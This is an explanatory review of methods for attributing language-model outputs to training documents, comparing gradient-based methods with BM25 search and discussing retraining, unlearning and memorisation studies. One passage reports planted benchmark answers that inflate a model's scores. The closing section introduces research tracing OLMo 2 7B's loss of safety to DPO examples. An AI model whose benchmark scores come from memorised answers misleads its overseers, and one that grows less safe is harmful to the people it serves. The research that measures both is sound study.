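A document's influence on an output can also be estimated in reverse, by training the model on the output and measuring how its loss on the document changes. This works because the product of the two gradients is the same in either order. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) describes DABGO, a method from ETH Zurich that takes this approach. DABGO makes two copies of a model. It trains one copy on the output for ten steps, which makes the output more probable, and trains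 the other for ten steps in the opposite direction. It then measures the loss of both copies on every training sample and ranks highest the samples whose loss differs most between the copies.

Each step also divides the gradient by F, the Fisher information, which is large for parameters that matter to much of the training data. This keeps the copies from forgetting everything else. For small steps with a combined size of s, the score is approximately

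$$\left|L(z,\theta_-)-L(z,\theta_+)\right|\approx 2s\left|\nabla L(z,\theta)^{\top}F^{-1}\nabla L(q,\theta)\right|.$$

This is close to Koh and Liang's formula, with F in place of the Hessian and without the sign. DABGO therefore doesn't distinguish documents that made the output more probable from those that made it less probable.

Berdoz and colleagues trained two small models modeled on OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2, one on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and the other on 2 million tokens of Project Gutenberg books. To compare methods, they trained the model for one step on each method's ten highest-ranked samples and measured how much the probability of the output changed, in either direction.

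| How the ten samples were chosen | Change, Wikipedia model | Change, Gutenberg model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 8.8% | 50.0% |
| TrackStar | 8.9% | 56.2% |
| Gecko, an embedding search | 29.9% | 215.8% |
| BM25 | 57.0% | 103.0% |
| DABGO | 77.7% | 355.1% |

TrackStar scores barely above chance, but the comparison omitted the query-dependent part of its Hessian correction and used very small models. The Gutenberg results are also hard to interpret because ten random samples change the output's probability by half.

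The team also ran a test that takes too much compute for most studies. For four outputs of the Gutenberg model, they removed the 20, 50 or 100 samples that each method ranked highest and retrained the model from scratch. Removing DABGO's samples raised the loss on the output more than removing any other method's. This is direct evidence of influence, but it comes from only four outputs and a corpus the size of a few dozen books.

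In one example, the Wikipedia model described ancient Rome as a civilization "centered on the city of Rome". DABGO's top result was an article containing that phrase, so an exact search would also have found it. TrackStar's top result was a list of rulers in the British Isles.

DABGO stores no gradients, but it needs two passes over the entire corpus for each output. A model uses about a third as much computing to read a text as to train on it, so tracing one sentence would take roughly two-thirds of the computing needed to train on the whole corpus once. Berdoz and colleagues acknowledge that this is impractical for large commercial models.

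### Scores for groups of documents

Estimates for single documents are noisy, but averaging can reduce the noise. If the errors are independent, the average over 10,000 documents has an error 100 times smaller than a single score. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* uses averaging to study which kinds of text support which abilities in Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model. Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty of Georgia Tech wrote the paper with Riedl and eight others, and it appeared at the language-model conference COLM in 2026.

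Olmo 3's pretraining data contains about 1.26 billion different documents. The Georgia Tech team used an existing classification of web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, and sampled up to 10,000 documents from each of the 576 combinations. The sample had 5.68 million documents, less than half a percent of the total. According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*, the study needed a fully open model because influence scores are meaningful only if the model trained on the documents.

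For each of four benchmarks, the team averaged the gradients of all the questions paired with their correct answers. They used TrackStar to compare every sampled document with this average, then averaged the scores within each group. The benchmarks were SocialIQA, which tests reasoning about everyday social situations; ARC-Challenge, which tests science reasoning; and two parts of MMLU, one on social science and one on science and technology.

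SocialIQA's scores across the 576 groups correlated only weakly with those of the other three benchmarks (0.06 to 0.22), which correlated strongly with one another (0.76 to 0.86). Technical documentation scored highest for those three. The top group for SocialIQA was customer-support text about literature, a label that covers short question-and-answer pages for book clubs. This group had negative scores for the other three benchmarks.

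That group is one of the smallest in the corpus, with about 34,000 documents and 10 million of the roughly 2 trillion tokens. The scores are averages per document, and the sample deliberately represents small and large groups equally. The scores indicate which text would be most useful per document, but a large group with a modest average may have contributed far more to the model's ability in total.

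To check the scores, the team made the model "unlearn" documents through additional training designed to remove what it had learned from them. Within each topic, they compared unlearning the documents with the highest scores for a benchmark and unlearning random documents. Riedl and colleagues give the results for 72 such pairs per benchmark, three for each topic:

| Benchmark | Extra loss of accuracy from unlearning high-scoring documents (median) | 95% confidence interval |
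|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 percentage points | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU, science and technology | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The scores clearly picked out useful documents for SocialIQA. For the two parts of MMLU the effect was small or absent, and for ARC-Challenge unlearning random documents did slightly more damage than unlearning the selected ones. The team also chose documents for the test by their individual scores within a topic, so the test doesn't directly check the map of 576 groups. Unlearning is only a substitute for training without the documents, which was beyond the team's budget. The whole project took about 37,000 hours on H200 graphics processors, including the time to classify the corpus.

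The team repeated the study on two other open models, Comma and DCLM-Baseline, which have about the same number of parameters but different training data. The unlearning test again supported the scores, but the map of influential groups differed for each model and its corpus, so a map made for Olmo 3 may not hold for another model.

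## Do text search and gradient-based methods pick the same documents?

Text search and gradient-based methods usually pick different documents. Keyword search tends to find documents that state a fact, while gradient-based methods tend to find documents that change the model's prediction. Researchers have mostly used BM25 as the text search method in this comparison. None of the studies below tests the kind of exact phrase matching that OLMoTrace performs, so they provide only indirect evidence about that tool.

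### An early win for keyword search

*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a method can find the text that taught a model a fact, which requires facts with known sources. The researchers continued training mT5, a multilingual model from Google, on Wikipedia sentences labelled with the facts they state. They then selected facts that mT5 got wrong before this extra training and right afterwards, and treated the sentences stating those facts as the true sources.

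They scored each method by its mean reciprocal rank (MRR). If rank_q is the position of the first true source for a fact q, and Q is the set of facts, then

$$\mathrm{MRR}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{1}{\mathrm{rank}_q}.$$

A method that puts a true source first for one fact and fourth for another scores (1 + 1/4)/2, or 0.625.

BM25 scored 0.78 without using the model. TracIn scored 0.62 at best, a comparison of the model's internal vectors scored 0.64, and a combination of the two scored 0.68. But the combination matched BM25 on the share of true sources in the top ten, at about 61%.

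Akyürek and colleagues suspected that the test favoured BM25. The questions shared many words with their sources, and mT5's pretraining data already included Wikipedia, so the extra training may have left only a weak trace in its gradients. They built a second test from invented facts, in which the same entity could appear as "entity-4" or "IV-entity". TracIn scored 1.00 on this test and BM25 scored 0.88.

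A year later, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, ran the Wikipedia test with a smaller mT5 and a new gradient-based method, also called TRAK. BM25 again came first, with 0.77 to TRAK's 0.42. But they also checked what happened when they removed documents and repeated the extra training. They did this for 50 facts that the model had answered correctly:

| Sentences removed before retraining | Fall in accuracy |
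|---|---|
| TRAK's highest-ranked | 34% |
| BM25's highest-ranked | 10% |
| All those labelled as stating the facts | 12% |

Removing the text that stated the facts did much less damage than removing the text that TRAK selected. Park and colleagues suggest that the model may combine several facts or learn from patterns of wording. A sentence saying that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian could help it infer that a person from Korea is Korean. Since mT5 had already been trained on Wikipedia, it may also have needed only a little more training to recall some of the facts. The experiment is small, but it measures influence by retraining rather than approximating it.

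### The TrackStar experiments

Chang and colleagues made the comparison at a much larger scale, using an 8-billion-parameter model they had trained on C4. They wrote 5,415 facts, ranging from rare to very common, as prompts with correct answers. The methods first searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, an average of 2.5 of which stated each fact. They then searched all 365 million passages of C4, the model's entire training set.

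C4 has no labels for the facts it contains, so the team used a second language model to judge whether a passage supported an answer. They checked 200 of these judgments by hand and found that the model was wrong about 13% of the passages it accepted and 11% of those it rejected.

MRR and recall@10 measure support. Recall@10 here is the share of facts with at least one supporting document in the top ten. The tail-patch test measures influence. Its score is the average change in the answer's probability after one extra training step on one of the ten highest-ranked documents.

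| Documents searched | Method | MRR | Recall@10 | Tail-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences | BM25 | 0.592 | 0.773 | +0.41% |
| | Gecko (embedding search) | 0.620 | 0.794 | +0.31% |
| | TRAK | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.02% |
| | TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.496 | +0.90% |
| | Sentences labelled as stating the fact | – | – | +0.52% |
| All of C4 | BM25 | 0.687 | 0.845 | +0.83% |
| | Gecko (embedding search) | 0.636 | 0.826 | +0.54% |
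| | TrackStar | 0.338 | 0.515 | +2.11% |

In C4, BM25 found a supporting passage for 84.5% of the facts and TrackStar for only 51.5%. Yet a training step on one of TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer about 2.5 times as much as a step on one of BM25's. On the Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices had more effect than even the sentences labelled as stating the fact. The pattern was the same when the team reworded the prompts or counted only each method's top result.

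The tail-patch test has a built-in bias because it measures the effect of one extra training step on a document after the model is finished, which is close to what a gradient-based score predicts. It can also miss a document from which the model learned a fact early in training, since another step on that document may have little effect. The retraining results of Park and colleagues are important because they support the same conclusion without relying on an extra step.

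### Why small candidate sets misled

TRAK's MRR of 0.001 is far below the 0.42 that Park and colleagues reported, mostly because the search covered many more documents. Both earlier studies ranked the true sources against only about 300 wrong sentences per fact. When Chang and colleagues recreated that smaller test, TRAK scored 0.401.

A method that ranks true sources above most wrong sentences can still fail in a large corpus. Suppose it ranks a true source above 99% of the wrong sentences. With 300 wrong sentences, three rank higher, so the true source is fourth and its reciprocal rank is 0.25. With 19.6 million, about 196,000 rank higher, and the reciprocal rank is about 0.000005.

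Akyürek and colleagues used small sets of sentences because scoring every sentence took too much computing, and they warned that the scores were upper bounds. A third of the wrong sentences in these sets were BM25's top results, so BM25's score was exact and only the gradient-based methods' scores were inflated. They were therefore right that BM25 did better, but the small sets made its lead look smaller than it was.

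TRAK also has a flaw that mattered more in the larger search. It adjusts each gradient for how uncertain the model is about the text, but uses one average for a whole passage. Adjusting token by token raised its MRR from 0.001 to 0.122. TRAK also doesn't scale gradients to the same length, a step that Chang and colleagues found essential.

### What the influential documents contained

For facts that C4 mentions between 100 and 1,000 times, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten documents supported the answer. About another 40% contained at least part of the name of something in the question or answer. Some of the top results suggest how a document could help without stating the fact:

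| Prompt and answer | TrackStar's top document | Possible contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Disneyland is named after: Walt Disney | A page saying that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw | Places are often named after people |
| Lars Johansson speaks: Swedish | A family record of a Lars Johan Larsson, born in 1849 | A link between names and nationality |
| Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema's native language: Dutch | A biography saying that he was born in Amsterdam | A fact that makes the answer likely |
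| Cadillac was formed in the city of: Detroit | An announcement for a podcast about comics and games | None apparent |

The last column is interpretation, because Chang and colleagues did not test why each document ranked highly. Some results were clearly noise. For the prompt "Présent is in the following language", the model answered "English" instead of French, and one of the top results for that answer mostly repeated the notice "this entry is only available in English".

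The team also traced 1,592 answers that the model got wrong. Only 7.1% of the top documents supported these answers, and many of the supported answers were reasonable. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor, but the dataset listed "comedian" as the correct answer. Far more of the documents matched only part of a name, which is consistent with the model guessing from partial information.

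The gap between support and influence narrowed as models improved. TrackStar's MRR rose with model size and the amount of training, so the documents it identified as influential increasingly stated the fact as well. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable models learn facts more from text that states them. That is plausible, but their largest model answered only 32.4% of the full set of fact prompts correctly, and the gap may be different in today's much stronger models.

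### How far the rankings agree

In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared the rankings from twelve methods with each other, without assessing which was right. The methods came from four families: gradients, the model's internal states, separate embedding models, and word overlap. They fine-tuned seven open models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five tasks: general instructions, mathematics, programming, reading comprehension and fact tracing.

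One test draws 2,000 random pairs of documents for each query and uses one method's scores to predict which document in each pair another method ranks higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Average accuracy across models and tasks was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. For methods from different families, it exceeded 65% only between word overlap and embeddings. Word-overlap scores are therefore weak predictors of how a gradient-based method would rank the same documents.

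Even within the gradient-based family, two methods that correct the gradients in different ways reached only 56% accuracy on general instructions. Methods can also do well on this test while their full rankings barely correlate, which Schoenegger and Roth read as agreement about the relative importance of individual documents. But high accuracy does not necessarily mean agreement, because the test fits a weight for each query, and the weight can be negative. A method that exactly reverses another's order therefore counts as a perfect predictor, and an accuracy of 75% can mean that two methods order three-quarters of the pairs the same way or the opposite way. The weak results across families are easier to interpret because they rule out a strong relation in either direction.

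Schoenegger and Roth also read 60 sets of examples that the methods grouped as similar. BM25 often grouped examples because they shared a prompt template, such as a standard instruction to answer as a certain kind of person. Gradients and embeddings more often grouped examples with the same kind of task or response, such as step-by-step solutions. They sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements of a knowledge cutoff date, although the topics are unrelated.

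The study covers only 1,000 random documents for each model and task, so it can't show how well the methods agree on the top ten results from billions of documents. The models were fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Gradients from full pretraining might behave differently. The study also uses an unusual version of BM25 that treats two documents as similar if they share words with the same other documents, whereas an ordinary search compares the query with each document directly.

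### Why benchmarks disagree

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, designed a test that word overlap could not easily solve. They replaced some of the correct answers in a set of training examples with false ones, such as "Canada" for "Italy". In one altered example, the cheese caciocavallo came from Canada. A model trained on such examples sometimes made the same swap elsewhere, saying that Pietro Ferrero, an Italian, had died in Canada. The methods had to find the training examples that taught it the swap.

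The table compares this test with the older Wikipedia one. It gives recall@50, the share of the correct training examples that appear in the top 50 results. "Gradient similarity" is the cosine similarity between the gradients of the query and the training example.

| Test | Model | BM25 | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia facts | Pythia 1B | 0.780 | 0.226 |
| Wikipedia facts | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.866 | 0.257 |
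| Swapped answers | Pythia 1B | 0.305 | 0.493 |
| Swapped answers | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.313 | 0.626 |

Jiao and colleagues consider the new test fairer because it removes the advantage of shared words. But it also changes the question from which documents support an answer to which ones influence it. The caciocavallo example doesn't state where Ferrero died, so it can influence the answer but can't support it. A method built to find support unsurprisingly does badly on this test. The task didn't require gradients either, since comparing the model's internal states worked just as well for Llama 3.1 8B, with a recall of 0.625.

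Their retraining results are more informative. When they removed the ten examples ranked highest by LESS, a gradient-based method, and retrained Llama 3.1 8B, the model got 29% of the Wikipedia facts right, compared with 39% after removing BM25's top ten. Yet LESS had found only 3.6% of the labelled sources for those facts. Park and colleagues had found the same pattern, in which the method that was far worse at finding the stated fact was better at finding text the model relied on.

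In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed one property at a time to find out why benchmarks reach opposite conclusions. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model from Alibaba, on made-up knowledge, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. One task taught the model invented functions that always return the same value, and the other taught it arbitrary rules for sorting objects. If N documents taught a fact, a method's score was the fraction of those documents that appeared in its top N results.

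BM25 scored a perfect 1.00 on both tasks. On the function task, EK-FAC, a method that approximates influence functions, averaged 0.59, and TrackStar averaged 0.14. TRAK's score fell from 0.88 when each fact had one supporting document to 0.07 when each had 50. Adding documents that resembled the question but were about a different function reduced EK-FAC's average to 0.06 and TRAK's to zero.

Part of the problem was the usual training loss. If the model gives a token probability p, the gradient of the loss contains a factor of 1 − p. This factor is 0.01 for a token predicted with 99% confidence and 0.5 for one predicted with 50% confidence. A trained model often predicts the answer confidently, so the most relevant tokens contribute little to the gradient. The document's score then averages these few tokens with all the irrelevant ones.

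Yu and colleagues removed the factor by using the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens. On the functions, this raised EK-FAC to 1.00 and TrackStar to 0.96. With the lookalike documents added, EK-FAC still scored at least 0.99, but TrackStar dropped to 0.13. On the sorting rules, the best gradient-based method reached 0.55, still far behind BM25.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that BM25's perfect scores partly reflect the test's design, since BM25 can find the right documents by matching an invented function's name or a rule's particular words. But the gradient-based methods had access to the same documents and missed them, so unfair benchmarks can't explain all of their failures in earlier tests.

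Using the log-odds instead of the ordinary loss also helped in a retraining test on Wikipedia facts. Removing the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered accuracy by 46% with the log-odds and 30% with the ordinary loss. For TRAK, the drops were 40% and 8%. The 8% is well below the 34% that Park and colleagues measured on the same benchmark, which suggests that such results depend heavily on the model and the details of the experiment.

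### When cheap search is good enough

BM25 takes far less computation than gradient-based methods. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, it scored 5,000 documents in about six seconds on an ordinary processor. Scoring the same number with EK-FAC and two simpler gradient methods took about 39 hours on an A100, a powerful Nvidia graphics processor.

A user who wants a passage that states a fact has little reason to use gradients. BM25 and embedding search found supporting text more often than the gradient-based method in both of TrackStar's large searches. Their advantage should be greatest when the fact involves distinctive names and smaller when the source phrases the fact differently.

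Text search also did well at selecting pretraining data. Jiao and colleagues used several methods to choose text for the last part of a 1-billion-parameter model's training, then tested the model on seven benchmarks. At the later of the two stages they tried, the average score was 50.26 with either BM25 or gradient similarity, and 49.83 with random selection. Gradient similarity needed eleven times as much computing as BM25. Selecting text with a small classifier that rates a page's educational value gave a higher average, 50.63.

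When used to choose fine-tuning data, both methods did worse than random selection on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. A model trained on randomly chosen examples averaged 65.6, compared with 62.5 for examples chosen by BM25 and 64.2 for those chosen by LESS.

BM25 is a poor substitute for gradient-based methods for choosing which documents to remove to change a model's behavior. In the retraining tests of Park and colleagues and of Jiao and colleagues, the best gradient-based methods identified the responsible documents better than BM25 did. In the test with swapped answers, Llama 3.1 8B still gave the false answer 27% of the time after the documents chosen by BM25 were removed, compared with 1% for those chosen by gradient similarity. Word overlap is also risky for instruction data, where thousands of examples may share a template.

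When Jiao and colleagues searched fine-tuning data for unsafe examples, the gradient-based methods often confused harmful answers with refusals of similar requests. WildGuard, a model trained to recognise unsafe content, made far fewer such mistakes.

A common compromise is to pick a shortlist with a fast search and compute gradients only for the documents on it. This saves a lot of computation, but the gradient-based method can't recover a document that the search left out. For the Disneyland question, BM25 would probably fill the shortlist with pages about Disneyland and Walt Disney, and the page about Gerlaw City would never be scored. Schoenegger and Roth therefore recommend choosing the shortlist with a method from the same family that needs less computation, such as a simpler gradient-based one.

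## Does a matching document show what caused the output?

OLMoTrace relies on the heuristic that training examples with similar wording are "likely to be influential", but Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret the retrieved documents "as having a causal effect on the LM output". The two statements are compatible because documents with similar wording could tend to be influential even if a particular retrieved document had no effect on the output.

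A causal claim compares two training histories. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the influence of a training document x on another text x′ as

$$\mathrm{infl}(x\Rightarrow x')=\mathbb{E}\,[M(x')\mid x\text{ in training}]-\mathbb{E}\,[M(x')\mid x\text{ not in training}].$$

M(x′) is the share of tokens in x′ that a model predicts correctly. The formula uses averages because two training runs differ by chance, and that difference would hide the effect of one document. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents, so each document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from that of the other 300.

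Shared wording plays no part in the formula, so an inference from matching text to influence can fail in both directions.

### A match without influence

A match on a common phrase does not show that the matching document caused the output. If a response contains "It is one of the most popular" and OLMoTrace displays a recipe with those words, a model retrained without the recipe would still learn the phrase from the many other pages that contain it.

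The same can happen with a fact. Suppose 1,000 documents state the year a bridge opened, and a model trained on n of them gives the right year with probability n/(n + 20). The formula is invented, but it is plausible that the first few documents help a lot and later ones add very little.

| Documents removed | Documents left | Probability of the right year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 98.04% |
| 1 | 999 | 98.04% |
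| 500 | 500 | 96.15% |
| 900 | 100 | 83.33% |
| 990 | 10 | 33.33% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0% |

Removing any one document lowers the probability by 0.002 percentage points, far too little to detect. If OLMoTrace displayed ten of them, removing all ten would lower the probability only to 98.02%. But the model could not give the right year if the whole group of documents were removed.

Removing all 1,000 documents together causes a drop of 98 percentage points, while the effects of removing each one separately add up to about 2. The Shapley value divides the credit differently, by averaging a document's contribution over every order in which the documents could have been added. The 1,000 documents are interchangeable, so each gets an equal share of about 0.1 points. This is a reasonable way to share the credit, but it doesn't mean that any one document was necessary.

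Zhang and colleagues measured how much training on a document helped models predict it. Among the roughly 38,000 documents with near-duplicates, the effect tended to be smaller for those with more near-duplicates (a correlation of −0.39). Two stock-market reports written from one template scored below 0.04 on this measure, while an unusual announcement in capital letters scored 0.65.

In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, each on a random half of a question-and-answer dataset. Some records were unique, while others had four near-copies that each differed from the original answer by one token.

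| | Unique records | Records with near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in loss on a record from training on it | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Similarity of the model's answer to the original (BLEU, 0 to 1) | 0.07 | 0.36 |

The models reproduced records with near-copies about five times as closely as records without them, although each record with near-copies had only a third as much influence on its own prediction. This makes it hard to treat a match as a cause, because the text a model is most likely to repeat, and a search is therefore most likely to find, tends to be text for which no single document has much influence.

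### Removing every document that states a fact

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues tested the influence of groups of documents. For a question such as where the poet Dante was born, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The multilingual model BLOOM answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

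That is only a correlation, since questions about obscure facts might be harder for other reasons. The team therefore trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4. They also selected 100 questions from each range of document counts, removed every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer of one of those questions, and trained another model on the remaining text. This removed about 30% of the corpus.

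Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many documents, but changed little on questions with few, because the first model could rarely answer those anyway. Similarly, in the invented bridge example, the group of documents is necessary even though almost any one of them could be removed.

The experiment doesn't show whether the removed documents mattered because they stated the facts. Kandpal and colleagues read 300 of the documents their method selects. Only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some relevant information. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. The researchers compared the models only on questions whose documents they had removed. Comparing them on equally well-documented questions whose documents remained would have shown how much of the fall came from the shorter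 training. The effect of removing the documents is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

### Text that a model completes without having seen it

Training data can also influence an output without matching it verbatim. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* by deleting text and retraining. (The lead author is Ken Ziyu Liu, not infini-gram's Jiacheng Liu.) They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They took the first 50 tokens of each training document, gave the model the first 25 and checked whether it produced the other 25 exactly. It did for 151,598 sequences.

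The team deleted every exact copy of those 50-token sequences from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the sequences word for word. The researchers searched the original corpus for passages similar to a random selection of these and found near-duplicates every time, which had remained after the deletion because they differed slightly from the deleted text.

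A search of the filtered corpus for one of the full sequences would find nothing, but OLMoTrace looks for the longest matching pieces. If a near-duplicate differed only in its 25th token, the tool could still find the 24 tokens before it and the 25 after it. The 40% figure is therefore stronger evidence against searching for whole passages than against using OLMoTrace.

In a stricter test, the team also deleted any passage that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a completed sequence. The model still completed about 1% of the sequences, or roughly 1,500. Many of these followed a predictable pattern, such as counting in Roman numerals, so the model could predict the next tokens without having memorised them. A search for phrases of five or more tokens could not link these completions to their sources. The team found no sign of more creative generalisation in models with up to 2.8 billion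 parameters.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the work on unseen text using the OLMo-2-1B architecture. Their model completed 74.4% of the test sequences word for word, although the sequences did not appear in that form in its training data.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues tried to teach models a passage without ever showing it to them. They chose recent texts of about 250 tokens, including part of a *New York Times* article and part of a Google blog post, and made up to 2,000 altered versions of each. They then gave existing models a little extra training on these versions. Some ways of altering the text worked much better than others:

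- **Random replacements.** Replacing about half the tokens with random ones worked very well. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could then complete the original exactly, because different versions kept different tokens.
- **Random capitals.** Changing "This is a string" to something like "THIS Is A stRing" gives the text different tokens. This generally worked.
- **Separate chunks.** Surrounding 25-token pieces of the text with random tokens mostly failed. Some models succeeded with 100-token pieces.

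The added documents clearly caused the completions, because the originals were too recent to have been in the models' earlier training data. Yet a case-sensitive search for a long phrase could miss all of them. The researchers designed these documents to escape detection, so the results don't show how often this happens by accident. Ordinary web text contains misspelt copies, transcripts without punctuation and overlapping excerpts, which could have a similar effect.

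### Learning a method rather than an answer

The most influential document may also be one that teaches a method. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC, the approximation of influence functions described earlier, to score 5 million pretraining documents for 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. They then looked for the answers in the 500 highest-ranked documents for each question.

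| | 7-billion model | 35-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the team found steps of the solution in lower-ranked documents, so the answers to the mathematical questions were not simply missing from the sample.

Instead, the documents that ranked highly used the same method with other numbers. For questions about the slope of a line between two points, one high-ranking document was a JavaScript function that divides the difference in height by the difference in horizontal position. Documents explaining this calculation, in code or in mathematics, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help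 with others, as you would expect if the models had learned a procedure.

In OLMoTrace's arithmetic example, the tool matched OLMo's calculation of the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10 to a line in a training document. If OLMo works as Cohere's models appear to, many documents that apply the formula to other numbers could have contributed more than the one with the matching line, but an exact search for that line would not find them.

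The sample of 2.5 billion tokens was a small part of the models' training data, so it may have missed the decisive documents. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely because the top documents were so relevant to the questions. The influence scores also don't account for fine-tuning, although the fine-tuned models wrote the answers. Because the researchers estimated influence without retraining Cohere's models from scratch, they say such research can offer "evidence, and not proof".

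### When a match is good evidence

A match is good evidence of influence when the model would have been very unlikely to write the span without the document. Let p₁ be the probability of the span when the document is in the training data, and p₀ its probability when the document is missing. If p₁ is higher, the share of the span's appearances that depend on the document is

$$\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}=1-\frac{p_0}{p_1}.$$

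The numbers below are invented for illustration. Assuming 4 bits of information per token, the 30-token rare span has a p₀ of 2⁻¹²⁰, or about 10⁻³⁶. Assuming 2 bits per token, the 7-token common phrase has a p₀ of 2⁻¹⁴, or about 6.1 in 100,000.

| Span | p₁, with the document | p₀, without it | Share that depends on the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare 30-token span, no other copy | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 10³⁶ | Almost 100% |
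| The same span, with many other copies | 10 in 1,000 | 9.9 in 1,000 | 1% |
| Common 7-token phrase | 6.101 in 100,000 | 6.100 in 100,000 | 0.02% |

The middle row shows why length isn't enough, as with the much-copied software licence that Pythia reproduced.

A search can help estimate p₀. An exact count shows how many other copies the corpus holds, a soft search may find near-copies, and human writing suggests how often people produce the phrase independently. No search can measure p₁, because that depends on what the model learned. But if a model has written a rare 30-token span, coincidence is not a plausible explanation. The words must have come from the matching document, another version of it, or the user's prompt. A user who has ruled out the last two has strong evidence that the matching document was the source.

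Measurements by Zhang and colleagues support this reasoning. The researchers looked for pairs in which a training document had a large effect on a text held back for testing. They measured the effect as the increase in the share of tokens that the models predicted correctly.

| Training document and held-back text | Effect of the training document |
|---|---|
| The same Reuters report, word for word | 37.8 percentage points |
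| Nearly the same Associated Press report on two websites | 12.1 |
| Reports of one hockey game with slightly different wording | 6.7 |
| Reports of one food recall, one with far more detail | 3.6 |

Influence was highest where the texts were almost identical. Pages written from a common template were also very similar to each other, but each had little effect because the influence was spread across many of them. So the best evidence of influence is a long match that appears in almost no other documents.

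These models probably memorised more than most, because they were trained on the same data 60 times. The held-back texts were news reports written by people, and when the team repeated the analysis on articles written by a language model, the largest effects were about half the size.

### Which experiments can test the cause?

Several kinds of experiment can test whether a document influenced an output. The table ranks them by how directly they compare training with and without the document.

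| Method | What researchers compare | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Removal and retraining | Models trained with and without the documents | Cost, especially for single documents |
| Planted text | Models trained with and without an added text | Doesn't test documents that were already there |
| Unlearning | One model before and after an attempt to erase the documents' effect | May erase too little or too much |
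| One extra training step | One model before and after more training on a document | Tests an addition at the end of training |

Removal and retraining comes first because it produces the missing comparison, a model trained without the document. The result still depends on what else remains in the corpus. In the bridge example, a perfect experiment that removed one document would correctly find almost no influence, and a researcher could wrongly conclude from this that the model hadn't learned the year from text of this kind. Removing whole groups of documents avoids that mistake, and the larger effects are easier to separate from chance. Zhang and colleagues needed about 100 models before their rankings of single documents became fairly stable, and nobody could afford to train that many large language models.

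Researchers can control the source by planting text in the training data. An invented fact has no other copies, and they can choose how often it appears. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten such experiments in a single training run of 210 billion tokens, changing 1.8% of the data. In one, they added benchmark questions with their answers. Questions that appeared four times raised the model's score on them to about one percentage point above what its real ability would explain, and questions that appeared 144 times raised it to 19 points above. Experiments that share a run could affect each other, but the researchers tested for this separately and found negligible interactions. The larger limitation is that planted text may affect the model differently from the document a user wants to know about.

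Unlearning avoids full retraining, but researchers use the word for two different goals, as Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*. "Untraining" should leave the model as if it had never been trained on the chosen examples. "Unlearning" in their narrower sense should remove the whole behaviour or concept that the examples represent. Untraining one document about the bridge should barely affect the model's answer, because 999 others still contain it. If the model can no longer give the year, the method has removed more than that document's influence. The unlearning test in *Capability Provenance* could also have this problem.

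The tail-patch test of Chang and colleagues, which trains the model for one extra step, is the weakest of the four tests because it can miss what the model learned early in training. If the model had already seen 1,000 documents about the bridge, one more would raise the probability of the right year by only 0.002 percentage points.

Gradient scores only estimate what such experiments would find. A high score is a better reason than a text match to suspect that a document influenced the output, but either suspicion still needs to be tested by experiment.

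### Tracing bad behaviour to post-training examples

Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, traced a behaviour of OLMo 2 7B to training examples and then retrained the model to test the link (*Probe-Based Data Attribution*, 2026). The model had become less safe during direct preference optimisation (DPO), a stage of post-training in which it learned from pairs of responses to favour the one marked as better.

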